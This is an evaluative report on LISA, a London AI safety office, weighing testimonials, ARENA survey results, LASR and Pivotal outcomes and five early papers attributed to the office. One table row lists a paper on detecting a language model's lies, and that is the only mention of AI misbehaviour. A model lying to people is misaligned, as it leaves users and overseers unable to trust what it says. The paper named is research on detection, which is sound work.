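Fox and colleagues argued that ordinary offices are poorly suited to AI safety research, partly because some conversations about it are too sensitive to have among strangers. In a specialist office, a researcher can ask a neighbour to help with a piece of software or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in an idea. An office shared by many small organisations can also attract well-known speakers more easily than each could alone.

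The meals and operational support are also meant to save a five-person research organisation the time it would spend running an office.

LISA collected examples from its early tenants in *Testimonials Member Organisations*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo wrote that the office had led to several research collaborations. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs had met an ARENA graduate there who became the company's first full-time research employee. BlueDot found extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the British government. Henry Sleight wrote that one MATS participant had taken a job with a LISA member organisation and that others had started projects with people they met at the office.

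Individual researchers gave similar accounts. Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR.AI, told LISA that he had been able to question Arthur Conmy in person about a paper he was building on.

These testimonials show that the office sometimes worked as its founders intended, but not how often. LISA chose them and used them to raise money, and four of the five people who wrote on behalf of tenants sat on its advisory board. The testimonials also can't show what would have happened without LISA. For example, Leap Labs might have hired the same person through an advertisement.

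Callum McDougall's testimonial for ARENA mostly describes the benefits of running ARENA's second course alongside MATS participants in an earlier office. That course ran from 22 May to 30 June 2023, before LISA opened, so the testimonial is evidence for the benefits of sharing an office in general.

### What ARENA's figures show

ARENA has published the most detailed results of any programme at LISA. Its three most recent known courses there, held between September 2025 and June 2026, had 82 participants in total. ARENA received 571 applications for the last course, which 27 people started and 26 finished.

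ARENA surveyed all 26 before the course and again on the last day. They rated their own skills out of ten, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote longer comments, which ARENA's staff grouped by theme. The average self-rating, which measures confidence and may not match skill, rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error.

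On the last day of the ARENA course, six participants had a full-time AI safety job starting within four months. Another six were in at least one hiring process, eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later and one did not plan to work in the field. But all six with jobs had received their offers before the course began, so it can't have led to those offers.

ARENA attributed two of the hiring processes directly to participants' time at ARENA and LISA. It called these "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that people would not otherwise have got, although both people were still candidates. After the previous course, which had 29 participants, ARENA attributed one hiring process to the course and its location. In total, ARENA credited the two courses with three hiring processes and no confirmed jobs among 55 participants.

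This probably understates the effect, because few people can find a job during a five-week course. A survey of the same people a year later would be much more useful, especially if it also covered applicants who narrowly missed a place. Eight of the 26 had already been in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived, so some would probably have found jobs in the field anyway.

The participants gave an average score of 9.4 out of ten for how much being in the office had added to their experience, compared with 8.7 for the teaching and 8.1 for the exercises. The average for the previous course was 9.9.

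However, the question did not separate being at LISA from being in a room with the rest of the class. Several comments praised working in pairs and being away from distractions, which another good office could also offer, whereas LISA's particular contribution is the other people in the building.

Participants' comments help to separate LISA's contribution from ARENA's. When ARENA asked participants to name the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned technical skills and 12 mentioned personal connections in the field. The skills came mainly from ARENA's teachers and exercises. LISA probably deserves more credit for the connections, since participants repeatedly wrote that they had learnt most about the wider field over lunch and dinner, often from people in other programmes. Some of the connections must have been with classmates, though.

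Hobbhahn, whose company works in the same building, also spoke to the class twice. LISA's founders hoped neighbours would help each other in this way, although a speaker based elsewhere in London could also have come.

The main complaint was crowding. Four participants found the office congested enough to affect their concentration, and some mentioned talks held next to the main working area. Others had trouble with the entry app and a new turnstile. MATS, LISA's largest early programme, already had its Central Street office by then, so LISA was short of space even with MATS at least partly elsewhere.

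### LASR and Pivotal

The best evidence of LASR's contribution is its papers. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted half of the papers from LASR's spring 2025 course. Three LASR papers were in the main 2025 conference, and the organisers chose one for a talk. These decisions are more independent evidence than participants' self-ratings because conference reviewers made them.

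LASR also claims that 90% of its past participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It names employers including AISI, Apollo and OpenAI, but does not say how many people the figure covers, how and when after the course it traced them, or whether a temporary fellowship counts. LASR looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so the high figure partly reflects whom it selects.

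It is unclear how much the office has contributed to LASR's success. LASR organises the teams and finds their supervisors, who have come from Google DeepMind, AISI, Apollo and universities. Having Apollo in the building may make some supervision easier, but most supervisors work elsewhere.

Pivotal reports in its call for applicants, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, that about 70% of its recent fellows continued their research on funded extensions of up to six months. These extensions gave fellows more time for research but are not permanent jobs.

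Pivotal also provides some of the best evidence that LISA has brought activity to Britain, although London itself was part of the attraction. When a reader asked why Pivotal had moved its fellowship from Switzerland to London, its team replied that the Swiss network was comparatively small and that London, "especially" LISA, offered fellows a richer intellectual environment. Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* advertised a seventh cohort, which was to work at LISA from February to April 2026.

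None of the programmes has compared a course at LISA with a similar one elsewhere, so the office's effect can't be quantified. A permanent office can, however, host one course after another and spread the cost between them. ARENA, for example, needs about 30 desks, meals and meeting rooms for five weeks at a time, so renting its own office all year would be wasteful.

### Five early papers

In its Manifund application, LISA listed five recent papers with authors "primarily working from the LISA offices". All five went online as preprints within about five weeks of each other, around the time the office opened in September 2023.

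| Paper | First online | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Taken out of Context* | 1 September 2023 | Whether a model can act on facts it has only read about in training |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 15 September 2023 | A way of splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand |
| *The Reversal Curse* | 21 September 2023 | Why a model that learns "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A" |
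| *How to Catch an AI Liar* | 26 September 2023 | Detecting a model's lies by asking it unrelated questions |
| *Copy Suppression* | 6 October 2023 | What one small component of a language model does |

Research papers like these usually take months. The first of the five appeared on the earliest day LISA could have been open, and the last came no more than five weeks later. LISA could have helped with final experiments or writing, but most of the work on all five must have been done before it opened.

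*Copy Suppression* has the clearest link to LISA's office. Neel Nanda, who supervised two of its authors, Conmy and McDougall, told LISA that they had worked from its office during MATS. He may have been including the office's predecessor. McDougall described MATS participants and other organisations sharing an office in early summer 2023, and BlueDot included in its three years with LISA a period in Moorgate, before LISA's first known premises in Whitechapel.

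If that is right, LISA was counting work from the London office it grew out of. This is reasonable as a history of the people involved, but the papers are weak evidence of what the new charity added. The same problem affects LISA's claim that residents in the MATS extension helped develop new lines of research, including sparse autoencoders. The paper on sparse autoencoders went online three days before the autumn 2023 extension began, so LISA may have meant an earlier extension.

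McDougall's later career is a better example of what LISA hoped for. He founded ARENA, which became one of LISA's most regular users, and now works at Google DeepMind. He still teaches on ARENA and has supervised a LASR team. He would probably have succeeded without LISA, but its office has given several programmes a place to benefit from his experience.

### AISI and the balance with policy

LISA's founders gave three answers to the objection that AISI made the office redundant. They said that AISI worked on evaluations and LISA on fundamental research, that the two organisations could work together, since Apollo was already one of AISI's partners, and that researchers benefited from a choice of places to work.

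The distinction between fundamental research and evaluation was never very clear, because Apollo specialises in evaluating AI models. The argument that LISA and AISI could work together has proved sounder. AISI staff have supervised LASR teams and spoken to ARENA's participants, and AISI has hired LASR graduates. AISI mainly needs trained researchers, and LISA houses courses that train them. New charities and independent researchers are also unlikely to get desks at a government institute.

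The reader who had asked for more legal and political researchers thought LISA planned a 70/30 split between technical and non-technical work, and suggested raising the 30% if LISA wanted to reach policy-makers. The reader argued that such researchers were needed to present technical findings realistically. Fox agreed that they were vital, but denied that the split was rigid and said LISA would judge each application on its merits.

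Fox also expected many members to be visitors from abroad or people who came in once or twice a week, and said that residents could bring guests. These arrangements would help with policy meetings even if few policy researchers had permanent desks. For instance, BlueDot had a civil servant working regularly from its space.

The balance may have shifted since then. IAPS and Tarbell both work outside technical research, and Pivotal accepts projects on governance and policy as well as technical safety. But there is no count of occupants by field, so it is unclear whether LISA has passed 30%.

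### Other hubs

Fox and colleagues compared LISA with Constellation and FAR Labs, two shared AI safety offices in Berkeley. FAR Labs belongs to FAR.AI, which has its own research teams, and Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship. LISA's planned fellowships probably never ran, so it depends more than either does on other organisations to do good work in its office.

London also has more offices for AI safety researchers than it did in 2024, when LISA's team could find no other office in the city just for AI safety. In 2025, GovAI tried offering co-working space and networking events at a new London office. That office and MATS's office in Central Street give some researchers an alternative to LISA, particularly those who work on governance or have a place on MATS. Small technical organisations and visiting courses have fewer options, and LISA still seems the most obvious place for them to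 ask for space.
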